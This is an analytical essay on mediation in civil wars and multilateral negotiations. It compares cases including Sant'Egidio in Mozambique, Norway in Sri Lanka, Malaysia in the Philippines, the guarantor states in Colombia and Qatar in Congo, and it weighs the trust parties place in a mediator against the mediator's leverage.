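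The Mozambican rebel group Renamo began as a proxy for neighbouring states. Rhodesia's intelligence service armed and trained it from 1977, in retaliation for Mozambique's support of the guerrillas fighting Rhodesia's white rulers (Vines 2018, in *Elite Bargains and Political Deals Project*). South Africa took over as sponsor in 1980. Renamo became notorious for mutilating civilians, and a later study of its former soldiers found that 87 percent were forced recruits. Frelimo, the Marxist party that governed Mozambique, called Renamo's members armed bandits, and Renamo considered Frelimo's government illegitimate. By late 1988 the government had concluded that it could not win the war.

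### How Sant'Egidio came to know both sides

Sant'Egidio's involvement in Mozambique began when Jaime Gonçalves, a Mozambican priest, befriended its members while studying in Rome in 1976. After becoming bishop of Beira the following year, he told them about Frelimo's restrictions on the churches. In 1981 the community arranged for him to meet Enrico Berlinguer, the leader of the Italian Communist Party, who offered to use his influence with Frelimo. Vines considers these contacts instrumental in opening a dialogue with the government. The community sent food and medicine in 1985 and 1987. It also arranged for President Samora Machel to meet the Pope, even though Machel refused to make the formal request the Vatican required.

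Sant'Egidio first had direct contact with Renamo in 1982, when it helped to negotiate the release of priests and nuns held by the rebels. It later persuaded the government to free an Italian friar whom Frelimo had accused of being Renamo's treasurer. In April 1989 Renamo sent a telex to the Pope and Sant'Egidio, asking for help to set up a ceasefire in one province. Renamo's leader, Afonso Dhlakama, visited Rome the following February.

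By 1990, Sant'Egidio had done favours for both sides in Mozambique's civil war, which few governments had done. Gentili (2013), in *Lessons Learned from the Mozambican Peace Process*, explains that one side or the other suspected every plausible state mediator of having its own agenda. Zimbabwe had troops in Mozambique fighting for the government, Kenya had supported Renamo since 1988, and Portugal was the former colonial power.

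An attempt at talks in Malawi shows how much this suspicion mattered. In June 1990 Tiny Rowland, the head of the British company Lonrho, flew Dhlakama to Blantyre to meet three Mozambican and three Zimbabwean ministers. Dhlakama changed his mind on arrival, and the ministers waited 11 hours for him in vain. According to Conciliation Resources, a peacebuilding organization, Rowland blamed a Kenyan official for telling Dhlakama that the Zimbabweans planned to assassinate him.

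Four weeks later, the two sides met in Rome. The military and international situations had hardly changed, so they cannot explain why this meeting took place when the earlier one had failed. Renamo's trust in its hosts is a likely reason, but Italy had also offered to pay for the talks, Rome was far from any Zimbabwean soldiers, and Dhlakama sent a delegation instead of going himself.

### What the mediators did at each deadlock

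Andrea Riccardi, the community's founder, opened the first session by quoting Pope John XXIII's advice to look for what unites people rather than what divides them. He called the delegations brothers in "the great Mozambican family". The parties repeated this language in their first joint statement but agreed on little else.

Mozambique's government and Renamo could not agree on who should mediate. IEEI's *The Road to Peace* (1996) recounts that the government wanted direct talks, with Zimbabwe and Kenya present in a role that would shrink over time. Renamo rejected Zimbabwe and wanted a more powerful third party that could make the government keep its promises. In the second round, when no government suited both sides, they asked their hosts, the Community of Sant'Egidio, to mediate. Its spokesman, Mario Marazziti, says in the Community's *Mozambique / Twenty years after the signing of the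 peace agreement* (2012) that it had only been a facilitator until then.

The team had four members. Riccardi and Matteo Zuppi, a priest, came from the community, and Gonçalves, by then an archbishop, came from the Mozambican church. Mario Raffaelli, who coordinated the team, represented the Italian government, the largest provider of aid and investment to Mozambique. A state with a good deal of leverage was therefore represented on the team from the start, though people often describe the case as mediation by a religious group.

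The parties signed a partial ceasefire in December 1990 and then made little progress for most of a year. The government wanted a full ceasefire before Renamo entered politics under a constitution that Frelimo had already written. Renamo wanted to change the constitution and create a joint army before any election. Its negotiators had little diplomatic experience, and the mediators helped them turn vague requests into proposals that the government could answer. They also worked on personal relations. The Community of Sant'Egidio describes a lunch in a garden outside Rome for the heads of the two delegations, Armando Guebuza and Raul Domingos, who had fought each other for almost 15 years and had never spoken directly.

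Marazziti thinks the slow pace helped the peace last, because guerrillas needed time to become politicians. That may be true, but people were dying in the meantime, and he admits that missionaries in Mozambique were impatient with the delay.

By 1992 the two leaders needed to meet. President Joaquim Chissano, Machel's successor, feared that a meeting would give Dhlakama legitimacy, and Dhlakama wanted guarantees about the elections first. *Landscape after battle* (1992), a press report, credits President Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe with getting them to agree. Mugabe was an ally of the government, and Renamo had refused his mediation two years earlier. Rowland had brought him and Dhlakama together in January, though Dhlakama almost stayed away because of a rumour that the Zimbabweans would arrest him. The Independent reported that Mugabe introduced Chissano and Dhlakama in a Rome hotel in August,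 and that the two talked until dawn.

Mugabe's success fits Zartman and Touval's argument that a friend of one side can be useful to the other. Renamo also wanted to negotiate about Zimbabwe's troops, since it had long demanded that foreign soldiers leave. But Dhlakama could benefit from Mugabe's influence only once he believed it was safe to meet him, and by then he had spent two years learning to negotiate.

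The last deadlock came in the first days of October, when the leaders were already due to sign. They had not settled who would control Renamo-held land between the ceasefire and the elections. The government feared losing sovereignty, and Renamo feared giving up its territory in return for a promise. For three days the mediators went back and forth between the two sides' headquarters. In the final agreement, the government kept sovereignty over the whole country but had to appoint local administrators from whichever side held each area. A commission of the mediators and representatives of both sides would decide disputed cases.

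*Mozambique* (2013), a case study from Georgetown University's Berkley Center, concludes that Sant'Egidio had no direct influence on the substantive compromises. That seems too strong, because the mediators carried proposals between the parties on the last and hardest issue, and the parties then gave them a role in carrying out the solution. However, Marazziti does not explain who thought of it, so the mediators may have done more to make the solution acceptable than to invent it.

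### Who paid, and who sent the troops

As the talks went on, Renamo asked for more money. Vines reports that it wanted $3 million in December 1991 and $10 million to $12 million by June 1992. Its final demand, just before the ceasefire, was for $6 million to $8 million to turn itself into a political party. One Italian diplomat recalled having "a bag full of cash for eventualities". Italy and Lonrho both secretly promised to pay Renamo after the ceasefire.

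Italy was already paying Renamo's living costs in Rome. The news site Club of Mozambique, summarizing a 2014 book by the British negotiator Jonathan Powell, reports that the Italians bought the rebels designer suits and paid the $60,000 in telephone bills they ran up in the first seven months of 1992. It puts Italy's total spending on the peace process at $20 million by the time the parties signed.

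Rowland had business reasons for wanting peace, since Lonrho owned mines and farms in Mozambique and had been paying Renamo to leave them alone. Vines argues in *The business of peace* that the Rome talks might have dragged on without his money. The government was open to financial pressure as well. By one estimate, foreign aid came to nearly 90 percent of Mozambique's national income in 1994.

Sant'Egidio's role shrank in June 1992, when the talks turned to military questions and the United States, France, Britain and Portugal joined as observers. Its mediators had accepted this plan only reluctantly. Vines suggests they may have worried about losing momentum, influence and credit.

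The United Nations joined the talks in August and later sent a force of up to 7,500 people to oversee the ceasefire and the disbanding of the two armies. Donors set up a fund of about $15 million to help Renamo become a political party, and Italy provided more than $11 million of it. Demobilized soldiers received two years of payments.

### Trust and leverage in Mozambique

There are good reasons to doubt that trust in the mediators produced the agreement. IEEI attributes the agreement to exhaustion, a lack of resources to continue the war, and pressure from inside and outside the country. The talks sped up in late 1991, after drought had made it hard for Renamo to feed its fighters and South Africa had cut the group's supply lines. The parties had trusted Sant'Egidio since 1990, so their trust cannot explain why they settled in 1992 and not earlier.

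It can better explain why they talked at all, and why they kept coming back during a year when they agreed on almost nothing. States with far more power had failed to get the two sides into one room. Powell thinks that Sant'Egidio's lack of power and prestige made it less threatening to them, but that larger powers also had to be available to offer rewards and make threats.

Kydd's argument implies that a mediator who wanted only peace could not have credibly warned either side in Mozambique about its enemy, but after 15 years of war neither side needed such a warning. Both were more worried about what would happen after they disarmed, and Gentili argues that only powerful outsiders could give them a credible guarantee about that.

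The United Nations peacekeepers who were meant to guarantee Mozambique's peace agreement arrived late. Renamo seized four towns within two weeks of the signing, when the UN had hardly any personnel in the country, and the government retook them within a month. The slow deployment also delayed the elections by a year, to 1994. The expectation of peacekeepers may have helped the ceasefire hold, but it seems likely that neither army wanted to go on fighting.

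The peace lasted until 2013, when Renamo resumed limited attacks. It had kept several hundred armed men under a provision about bodyguards for its leader. For new talks in 2016, each side asked three people or institutions to name mediators. Renamo's three included the European Union, which sent Raffaelli and Angelo Romano of Sant'Egidio. Both sides had once chosen these mediators together, but now they returned through Renamo's list. By November, Dhlakama and President Filipe Nyusi were frustrated with intrigues around the talks and began dealing with each other directly. Dhlakama announced a truce the following month.

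### Church bodies in Sudan

Church mediators and a head of state had divided the work in a similar way in Sudan in 1972. The World Council of Churches and the All Africa Conference of Churches brought Sudan's government and the southern rebels together in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia. Both had supported relief work in the south, but the government still accepted them. Burgess Carr, a Liberian clergyman who led the All Africa Conference, chaired the talks. When the parties disagreed about the army, Ethiopia's emperor, Haile Selassie, helped them reach a compromise under which southerners would make up half of the 12,000 troops in the south.

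The agreement ended 17 years of war and gave the south its own regional government. Unlike Mozambique's, it did not bring in a large international force. President Jaafar Nimeiri, whose government had signed it, dismantled the southern government in 1983, and the war resumed. The churches' standing with both sides had helped produce the agreement, but it gave the churches no way to stop Nimeiri from breaking it.

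### Trusted insiders in Nicaragua

Unlike Sant'Egidio, which was foreign to Mozambique despite its close ties there, the mediators on Nicaragua's Atlantic coast in the late 1980s lived among the people who were fighting. Miskito and other indigenous rebels had taken up arms against the left-wing Sandinista government. Most of the region's people belonged to the Moravian Church, a Protestant denomination. Moravian pastors led a commission to negotiate between the two sides, with help from Nicaraguan Baptists.

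Wehr and Lederach (1991), in *Mediating Conflict in Central America*, used this case to describe what they called the "insider-partial" mediator, who belongs to the society in conflict, often has closer ties to one side, and earns trust through those relationships. They use the Spanish word *confianza* for this trust, which people place in someone they know well rather than in an office or a qualification. The more familiar "outsider-neutral" mediator comes from elsewhere, and the parties trust this person for having no connection to them or to the dispute.

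When a party first meets an outside mediator, it has little evidence to judge by except the absence of any obvious reason for favouritism. But if it has known a pastor for ten years, it has seen how he behaves when his friends are in the wrong, and may be able to predict what he will do with a secret. It may therefore trust him even if it knows that he leans toward the other side.

The magazine For A Change, which interviewed Lederach about the talks, reports that the Sandinistas accepted the Moravians because the two groups had built good relationships in the early 1980s. Lederach considers it crucial that both sides knew and trusted the Moravians. The commission asked him to join as a technical assistant, and he spent two years helping to negotiate the safe return of exiled indigenous leaders. He also carried messages between those leaders and Tomás Borge, the Sandinista interior minister.

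Lederach's own role complicates the theory a little, because he was an outsider, an American Mennonite whom the insiders brought in. Another outsider, the former American president Jimmy Carter, helped settle the terms on which the indigenous leaders came home for the 1990 election. The insiders had started the talks and kept them going, but they had outside help in concluding them. The Rome team also included both insiders and outsiders, since Gonçalves came from a part of Mozambique where much of the war took place.

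Wehr and Lederach's evidence comes from a region where, they stress, personal trust is especially important, and Lederach took part in the mediation he was analysing. Roepstorff and Bernhard (2013), in *Insider Mediation in Peace Processes*, treat closeness as an asset more generally, in contrast to the ideal of the distant, impartial mediator taught in Western training courses. But insiders can lose their position quickly if the conflict reaches their own institution, as happened to Nicaragua's Catholic bishops 30 years after the mediation Lederach took part in.

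### When the mediator becomes an opponent

In April 2018, Nicaraguans protested against pension changes, and police and armed government supporters killed dozens of people. President Daniel Ortega, a Sandinista who had also led the government in the 1980s, asked the bishops to mediate. They accepted and opened a national dialogue on 16 May.

Before the bishops proposed a way to end the crisis, priests had sheltered protesters in their churches and several bishops had publicly condemned the killings. The proposal, which they gave Ortega on 7 June, included early elections. His opponents wanted him out of office, so shortening his term looked much closer to their position than to his. He rejected early elections a month later. On 9 July, a pro-government crowd attacked a group of bishops in the town of Diriamba, and on 19 July Ortega told a rally that the bishops were part of a coup. He said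 he had thought they were mediators until he saw their proposal.

By Ortega's account, the bishops lost their neutrality when they stopped carrying messages and started drafting terms. The timing gives some reason to doubt him. He didn't make the accusation in public for six weeks, until two days after his forces had retaken Monimbó, one of the last centres of the protests. In April, when he was in danger of losing control of the country, he had accepted mediation by bishops who openly sympathised with the protesters. By mid-July he had much less need of a mediator. The proposal may have changed his opinion of the bishops, or it may just have given him a reason to end talks that were no longer useful.

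The bishops probably could not have avoided the accusation. If they had kept silent about the killings and proposed nothing that threatened Ortega, the protesters would probably have stopped trusting them. A foreign mediator would have faced the same problem with the draft, but would not have had parishioners on the barricades.

### Papal mediation between states

The papacy's mediation between Argentina and Chile tested religious authority in a dispute between two governments. Both claimed three small islands at the mouth of the Beagle Channel, near the southern tip of South America, and the surrounding sea. Arbitrators awarded the islands to Chile in 1977, but Argentina rejected the decision, and by December 1978 the two countries were about to go to war. Pope John Paul II sent Cardinal Antonio Samorè, who persuaded both to renounce force and accept papal mediation in January 1979.

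In December 1980 the Pope proposed that Chile keep the islands and that the two countries share rights in a zone of the sea. Chile accepted. Argentina's military rulers never accepted, but they also didn't go to war or openly reject the Pope's proposal, which would have been awkward in a mostly Catholic country. The deadlock ended after Argentina lost the Falklands War and returned to democracy. Its new president, Raúl Alfonsín, put a revised treaty to the voters, and about four in five approved it. The treaty, signed in November 1984, let Chile keep the islands and gave Argentina most of the disputed waters.

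The Pope's standing seems to have helped most at the beginning, when both governments needed a way to step back from war without appearing to give in to each other. It could not make the Argentine junta accept terms it disliked, and agreement required a change of government and better terms at sea.

Shared religion may have mattered too. In May 2025 the newly elected Pope Leo XIV offered to host talks between Russia and Ukraine at the Vatican. Ukraine was willing, but Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, said it would be inelegant for two Orthodox countries to discuss their conflict on Catholic ground. The delegations next met in Istanbul, a mostly Muslim city, so religion was perhaps not Russia's only objection. Russia did accept the Vatican's help with smaller matters. Cardinal Zuppi, who had mediated in Rome as a young priest, had been working since 2023 on prisoner exchanges and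 the return of Ukrainian children from Russia.

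## States as mediators in civil wars

A government that mediates in another country's civil war can offer aid and send monitors, which a church rarely can, but the parties may also worry about its foreign policy. Many Sri Lankans came to see even Norway as friendly to the rebels within a few years of it beginning work there in 1999, although it was a small, distant country with no strategic interests in Sri Lanka.

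### Norway in Sri Lanka

The Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam, or Tamil Tigers, had been fighting since 1983 for a separate state in the north and east of Sri Lanka, where many of the country's Tamil minority live. In 1998 they asked Erik Solheim, a Norwegian politician, to help get their chief negotiator, Anton Balasingham, abroad for a kidney operation. Solheim did so with the secret agreement of Sri Lankan officials, and Balasingham then asked Norway to act as a go-between.

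Norway's aid agency later paid for an outside evaluation of the whole effort, *Pawns of Peace* (Sørbø, Goodhand and colleagues, 2011). It reports that President Chandrika Kumaratunga asked the Tigers which third parties they would accept, and they named five countries. She chose Norway over Britain and Canada because those two might have stronger interests and more leverage. The Tigers wanted a powerful mediator, but Norway was at least a state and was willing to deal with them.

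Kumaratunga announced Norway's role on television in December 1999, days after a Tiger bomb blinded her in one eye. The Norwegians had hoped to keep it secret for longer. Within months, protesters demonstrated outside their embassy, and in November 2000 Sinhalese nationalists burned an effigy of Solheim. Norway had not yet brokered anything, so the first accusations were a reaction to its role rather than its performance.

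The government and the Tigers agreed to a ceasefire after Ranil Wickremesinghe, who had campaigned for peace, became prime minister in December 2001. The Tigers had by then fought the army to a stalemate. Norwegian diplomats carried drafts between the two sides, and Norwegian officers helped with the military details. The ceasefire of 22 February 2002 separated the armies, reopened roads and let unarmed Tigers travel in government territory. Monitors from the five Nordic countries, led by a Norwegian general, were to oversee it. The parties and India had wanted an entirely Norwegian mission with a weak mandate, but Norway brought in the other Nordic countries because it saw the danger of being both the only mediator and the only monitor.

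Six rounds of talks followed between September 2002 and March 2003. In December 2002 the negotiators agreed to explore federalism within a united Sri Lanka, but the Tigers' leader, Velupillai Prabhakaran, was unhappy that Balasingham had gone so far, and later rounds made no progress on a federal structure. The Tigers withdrew from the talks in April 2003. Full-scale war resumed in 2006 and ended in May 2009 with the Tigers' defeat.

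### Who thought Norway was partial

Several incidents made Norway look like a supporter of the Tigers. Solheim called Balasingham "your Excellency" at the first talks and was photographed accepting a gift from Prabhakaran. Kumaratunga complained formally about radio equipment that Norway had shipped to the Tigers, although the government's own peace secretariat had approved the shipment. In 2003 a leak of naval intelligence from the monitors let a Tiger shipment escape, and Kumaratunga had the head of the monitoring mission removed.

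Wickremesinghe's government, however, encouraged the Norwegians to build up their relations with the Tigers, because it hoped that training courses and foreign travel would make the Tigers less inclined to return to war. Kumaratunga, who was still president and commander-in-chief, belonged to a rival party. Wickremesinghe insisted on keeping her out of the ceasefire negotiations, and the Norwegians accepted this. By her account, he came to her office after the signing and threw the document on her desk. Norway was treating the two armed parties even-handedly, but in her view it had taken sides in a quarrel within the government. Many Sri Lankan Muslims, a third community with a stake in the east, also objected that the negotiators had left them out.

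Public support for Norway's efforts fell steadily. In polls, more than half of respondents approved of them at first, and 30 percent did in 2004. Other surveys put support at 13 percent in 2005 and 10 percent after Mahinda Rajapaksa became president that November.

Perceived bias does not easily explain why the peace failed, because the Tigers, whom Norway supposedly favoured, were the ones who left the talks. Sørbø and colleagues mostly blame other factors. Neither side had changed its basic aims, and the most the government could offer fell far short of the near-independence the Tigers wanted. A split in the Tigers in 2004 then gave the army a decisive advantage, so the government had less reason to make concessions.

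The failure of the talks also caused some of the perceived bias. After they broke down, and especially after the European Union listed the Tigers as a terrorist organization in 2006, other governments stopped dealing with the Tigers. Norway's approach changed little, but it looked more partial because it was the only state still talking to them.

Perceived bias probably did the most harm through elections. Rajapaksa won in 2005 by promising a harder line, with the support of voters who resented the peace process and the foreigners involved in it. The Tigers also contributed to his victory by stopping many Tamils from voting in a very close election, which Wickremesinghe would probably have won otherwise. Both warring parties still asked Norway to stay on after the fighting resumed, so neither had rejected it as a mediator.

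Norway could not guarantee anything to either side. Wickremesinghe obtained assurances from the United States and India that they would support the government if the talks failed. Nobody offered the Tigers similar assurances, and one person the evaluators interviewed described Prabhakaran as "obsessed" with the government's safety net. Balanced mediation, with a protector for each side, might have eased the Tigers' fears, but few governments would have wanted to protect them.

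Norway also let the parties decide what to discuss, which helped it gain their acceptance but allowed them to avoid the central political questions. The evaluators think it should have set minimum conditions from the start and probably withdrawn earlier. In 2006 Norway did insist on regular meetings with Prabhakaran and an end to the government's attempts to undermine it, but it got neither. The evaluators doubt that either party would have minded much if Norway had left, and a mediator in that position cannot gain leverage by threatening to leave.

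The evaluation relies heavily on Norwegian sources. The evaluators had access to the foreign ministry's archives, but the Tigers' senior leaders were dead and Rajapaksa's government did not take part. A Sri Lankan response, Groundviews' *the norwegian study a critique* (2011), calls the evaluation useful but "analytically flawed at its very core", and treats it as a record of how supporters of a "liberal peace" look back on the war.

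### India's part

India had far more leverage and far more at stake than Norway. Tens of millions of Tamils live in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, across a narrow strait from Sri Lanka. In the 1980s India supported Tamil militants, partly because it disliked Sri Lanka's growing ties with the United States. In 1987 it pressed the Sri Lankan government into an accord that promised more power to the provinces, and sent troops to keep the peace.

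The Tigers had not signed the accord, and within months Indian soldiers were fighting them. India withdrew in 1990 after losing more than a thousand men. The following year, a Tiger suicide bomber killed Rajiv Gandhi, who had sent the troops as prime minister. India was powerful enough to get the government to sign the accord and amend the constitution to create provincial councils, but it could not make the Tigers accept the accord, and it became a party to the war by trying to enforce it.

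India therefore kept its distance when Norway took over. Its foreign secretary's main question to the Norwegians was whether they were patient. But Sørbø and colleagues report that India would not accept more devolution than the 1987 amendment allowed, and did not want the Tigers to be part of the solution. One Indian informant told them that India backed Norway "because they thought it would not work anyway".

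When the war resumed, India gave the Sri Lankan government intelligence and radar surveillance. It would not sell offensive weapons, but it did not oppose the government's purchases from China because it feared pushing Sri Lanka closer to China. So Norway, a mediator with no stake in the war, depended on the goodwill of India, which had a large stake and whose interests lay increasingly with the government. Norway's neutrality gave it no influence over India's position.

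### Malaysia in the southern Philippines

Malaysia was a more obvious target for suspicion. The Moro Islamic Liberation Front was fighting for self-rule for Muslims in the southern Philippines, a mostly Catholic country. In 2000 President Joseph Estrada's army overran the Front's main camp, and the Front gave up on talks. In 2001 his successor, Gloria Macapagal Arroyo, asked Malaysia to help bring the Front back to negotiations. The Front wanted a Muslim country as mediator, and Malaysia was Muslim and close by.

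Many Filipinos thought Malaysia leaned toward the rebels. In the 1970s, politicians in the Malaysian state of Sabah had sheltered and helped arm an earlier Moro movement. The Philippines also has an old claim to Sabah, so critics could argue that Malaysia gained from keeping the Philippine government busy in the south. But Malaysia had received many refugees from the fighting and had little to gain from an unstable new state next to Sabah. It could therefore be closer to the rebels than to the government and still want a compromise.

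Malaysia hosted the talks, and its facilitator chaired them. From 2004 it also led an international team of unarmed monitors, at first with Brunei and Libya. Clashes became much rarer, but the decline began with a ceasefire in 2003, before the monitors arrived, so the monitors' presence cannot explain all of it.

In 2008 the negotiators completed an agreement on the Moros' ancestral lands. The Philippine Supreme Court halted it the day before it was due to be signed and later ruled it unconstitutional. Some of the Front's commanders attacked towns, and the fighting drove more than half a million people from their homes. Malaysia, frustrated with the slow progress, had already begun to withdraw monitors, and it pulled out the rest that year.

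The government dealt with its doubts by adding other outsiders instead of replacing Malaysia. In 2009 the two sides set up an International Contact Group, whose members could attend the talks and advise both parties. They included Britain, Japan, Turkey and private peacebuilding organizations. When the monitors returned in 2010, Norway and the European Union joined the team. Benigno Aquino's government, which took office that year, also thought the Malaysian facilitator favoured the rebels and asked for a new one. Malaysia replaced him in 2011.

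The two sides signed a framework agreement in 2012 and a comprehensive one in March 2014. In January 2015, 44 police commandos died when a raid led to a clash with the Front and other armed groups. The raid delayed the law needed to carry out the agreement, which was held up in Congress for years. Voters approved a new autonomous region in 2019, and former rebels led its first government. Disarmament has been slower, and the Front suspended it in 2025, saying the government had not kept its own promises. But the army and the Front have not gone back to war.

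The Philippine government reached an agreement through a mediator it distrusted, which counts against the idea that both sides must see a mediator as impartial. But the government agreed only after bringing in other observers and getting the facilitator replaced, so perceived partiality may have delayed the agreement.

The Front also gave up its demand for independence during these years. Malaysia may have used its friendship with the Front to persuade it to make this concession. But the Front had its own military and political reasons to settle for autonomy, and the sequence of events does not show whether Malaysian advice made a difference.

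### Guarantors and companions in Colombia

Colombia's government and the FARC, a Marxist guerrilla army that had fought since 1964, negotiated without a mediator in the usual sense. Their August 2012 agreement, which set the agenda for the talks, named Cuba and Norway as "guarantors" and Venezuela and Chile as countries that would "accompany" the process. The guarantors' diplomats attended the negotiations but generally did not propose terms. The title "guarantor" is misleading, because neither country promised to punish a party that broke its commitments.

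Each country was useful mainly to a particular side:

- Cuba hosted the talks. The FARC's leaders trusted its revolutionary government and could stay in Havana without fear of arrest or attack. Cuba could also tell them, as a friend, that armed struggle had no future.
- Norway paid some of the costs and supplied experts. The Colombian government was comfortable with a Western democracy, while the FARC could deal with a state that did not treat it as a terrorist organization. Norway had stopped aligning itself with the European Union's terrorist list in 2006 to protect its work as a mediator.
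- Venezuela's president, Hugo Chávez, had sympathised with the FARC, and some of its commanders sheltered in his country. He encouraged them to negotiate and helped get them to Havana.
- Chile, which had a conservative president when the talks began, reassured the government's side. It had a smaller part than the others.

The arrangement resembles balanced mediation, except that Cuba and Venezuela had more influence with the rebels than Chile needed to have with the government. The government could accept this imbalance because it was much stronger than the rebels and still had the United States as an ally.

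The guarantors mattered most when the talks were in danger. In November 2014 the FARC captured an army general, and President Juan Manuel Santos suspended the negotiations. Cuba and Norway helped negotiate the general's release, and he was free two weeks later. In July 2015, after the FARC had called off a unilateral ceasefire and the fighting had worsened, all four countries publicly urged both sides to reduce the violence. Within days the parties agreed on steps to do so. The appeal may have let them back down without seeming to give in to each other, though both also had strong reasons to save three years of work.

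Critics of the process, led by former president Álvaro Uribe, attacked the involvement of Cuba and Venezuela. In October 2016 voters narrowly rejected the final agreement, but the campaign against it focused on its terms, such as lenient sentences and guaranteed seats in Congress for the FARC. The negotiators revised it, and Congress approved the new version in November. A United Nations mission, rather than the guarantors, verified the ceasefire and collected the FARC's weapons in 2017. Some commanders took up arms again in 2019, and hundreds of former fighters have been murdered, but most of the organization disarmed and the FARC became a political party.

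### Qatar and the war in eastern Congo

Qatar often hosts groups that other governments refuse to meet. The Taliban opened an office in its capital, Doha, in 2013 and negotiated the withdrawal of American troops from Afghanistan there. Hamas has had a political office in the city since 2012.

Since April 2025 Qatar has mediated between the government of the Democratic Republic of Congo and the M23, a rebel movement supported by Rwanda. The M23 had captured Goma, the main city in the east, in January. President Félix Tshisekedi had long refused to negotiate with it directly. According to allAfrica's *Goma*, the two sides signed a declaration of principles in July 2025 and, on 15 November, a framework agreement that provides for eight protocols on subjects such as the ceasefire, humanitarian access and the return of displaced people.

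Qatar shares the mediation with other outsiders. When the parties met in Doha in February 2026 to discuss ceasefire monitoring, the United States and the African Union observed and Togo attended as the African Union's mediator, according to *DRC, M23 and AFC sign ceasefire in Doha* (2026) in Uganda's The Independent. The United States has also mediated between Congo and Rwanda, whose presidents signed an agreement in Washington in December 2025. Qatar therefore deals mainly with the rebels and the Congolese government, while the United States is better placed to put pressure on Rwanda.

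The parties have reached agreements much faster than they have carried them out. In April 2026 they agreed in Switzerland to protect aid deliveries and signed a memorandum under which a ceasefire verification body would start work within a week, according to Madhyamam's *Qatar's intervention; Crucial progress in Congo peace talks*. Gulf Times' *Qatar hails first DRC truce verification* (2026) reported the body's first field mission in late August, four months later. That month the parties also agreed on a timetable for the remaining negotiations and a mechanism to check whether they were keeping their commitments, Agence Afrique reports.

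In October 2026 the M23 and its political allies dissolved themselves into a new movement, the FRN, led by former Congolese president Joseph Kabila. A court had sentenced Kabila to death in his absence the year before. The FRN took over the rebels' commitments in the talks. By then the parties had signed three of the eight protocols but had carried out little of what they had agreed, according to allAfrica's *Kabila-Led FRN Takes Over Doha Peace Talks With Kinshasa*.

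The talks were in serious trouble by early December. On 30 November the FRN announced that it had taken several places in South Kivu, including Luvungi, about 50 kilometres from the strategic town of Uvira. The next day Kabila said the ceasefire no longer held and blamed the government, as Africanews' *Depuis Goma en RDC, Joseph Kabila prévient* (2026) reports. On 4 December hundreds of people marched in Goma to demand an end to the fighting, and one protester called on the mediators, the United Nations and the African Union to act. Africanews' *DR Congo–Rwanda* (2026) also quotes the analyst Gueule Mamlaka, who accuses both governments of hypocrisy and thinks stronger international pressure could have made them comply with the Washington agreement.

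The open complaint about the mediators in recent coverage comes from the rebels, though one might expect the Congolese government to distrust Qatar, which has invested in Rwanda's new international airport. Bertrand Bisimwa, one of the rebels' leaders, has criticised the mediators for "babysitting" the government, according to a headline carried by allAfrica. The headline does not single out Qatar.

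The rebels also still use Qatar as a channel. On 1 November they wrote to its mediators about Tshisekedi's plan to change the constitution, which could allow him a third term. They asked Qatar to get an official explanation from the government and put the matter on the agenda, and warned that the change could end the talks, as allAfrica's *FRN Warns Against Tshisekedi's Push to Change Constitution* (2026) reports. Qatar's access to both sides has made direct talks possible and kept them going for more than a year, but it has not given either side much reason to keep its promises.

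### What four cases can show

The cases differ in how people saw the mediators and in what happened:

| | Who chose the mediator | Who thought it partial | Main tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway in Sri Lanka | The president, from the rebels' list | The president and Sinhalese nationalists | Carrying messages, drafting, monitoring | Ceasefire in 2002, war again by 2006 |
| Malaysia in the Philippines | The government, with the rebels' agreement | The government and other critics | Hosting, presiding, monitoring | Peace agreement in 2014, no return to war |
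| Four states in Colombia | Both sides | Opponents of the talks | Hosting, witnessing, helping in crises | Peace agreement in 2016, most rebels disarmed |
| Qatar in Congo | Both sides accepted it | Rebels complained about the mediators | Hosting, carrying messages, helping to set up monitoring | Framework in 2025, heavy fighting in late 2026 |

Mediators do not always need to be seen as neutral to succeed. The Philippine government reached a lasting agreement with the Moro Islamic Liberation Front through Malaysia, which it believed to be closer to the rebels. Choosing a mediator with no strong interests also does not guarantee that it will continue to look impartial, as Norway's mediation in Sri Lanka shows.

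These four cases cannot show whether a mediator's partiality makes success more or less likely. They are well-known cases, picked because they differ in the mediator's reputation, so they can't be used to estimate how common each result is. The selection effects that affect the statistics apply here too, and four cases are too few to correct for them.

The wars also differed in ways that could explain the results regardless of who mediated. The Tamil Tigers held out for something close to a state, while the Moro Front accepted autonomy. The FARC came to the talks after years of military setbacks. A neighbouring government backs the Congolese rebels, who were gaining ground as the talks faltered. Norway took part in both the failed Sri Lankan talks and the successful Colombian ones, so its reputation for neutrality cannot explain the different outcomes. It also had to manage the Sri Lankan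 talks largely alone, whereas it shared the work in Colombia.

Whether a mediation counts as a success also depends on when it is judged. At the end of 2008, seven years after Malaysia began its work, the Philippine agreement had collapsed, hundreds of thousands of people had fled and the monitors had left. Anyone comparing the cases then would have counted Malaysia as a failure, and might well have blamed its closeness to the rebels.

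## Chairs of negotiations among many parties

Most talks to end a war have two or three parties, but the United Nations climate convention had 194 in 2010, and almost any of them could hold up a decision. That many parties make 18,721 possible pairs, so no government could sound out all the others in private. Governments cope partly by forming coalitions, such as the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for more than 130 developing countries. They also rely on a chair, the person or state that presides over the talks and usually controls the draft text.

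Walker and Biedenkopf (2020), in *Why Do Only Some Chairs Act as Successful Mediators?*, point out that a chair's formal powers cover only procedure, such as opening and closing sessions, limiting speeches and announcing decisions. To mediate, for example by hearing governments' private limits or proposing a compromise, a chair needs the governments' consent.

Governments at the climate conferences have never agreed on a rule for voting, so they decide by consensus. Some take consensus to mean unanimity, while others think it is enough if nearly everyone agrees and the rest stand aside. *Unanimity or standing aside* (2023) proposes that chairs openly invite dissenters to stand aside. Because the chair announces whether a consensus exists, they can sometimes decide which meaning applies.

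### Why states give chairs power

Although governments guard their authority closely, they give some of it to a chair. Tallberg (2006) argues in *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations* that they do so because talks among many parties tend to fail without one.

Negotiations among many parties can stall because the parties cannot agree on what to discuss or in what order. Suppose three governments must choose between a tax, a ban and a fund by majority vote. The first ranks them tax, ban, fund. The second ranks them ban, fund, tax, and the third ranks them fund, tax, ban. A majority then prefers the tax to the ban, the ban to the fund, and the fund to the tax, so the debate could continue indefinitely. A chair can end it by putting two options to a vote and then the winner against the third. But the option held back for the second vote will win, so the chair can choose the result by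 setting the order of the votes.

Another reason is that governments hide how much they would concede, so they may miss a deal they all want. In private meetings they tell the chair more than they tell each other, and the chair can use this information to write a single text that replaces dozens of competing proposals. A chair's text also avoids reactive devaluation, as long as no government thinks an adversary wrote it. Finally, a group that has to deal with outsiders needs someone to speak for it.

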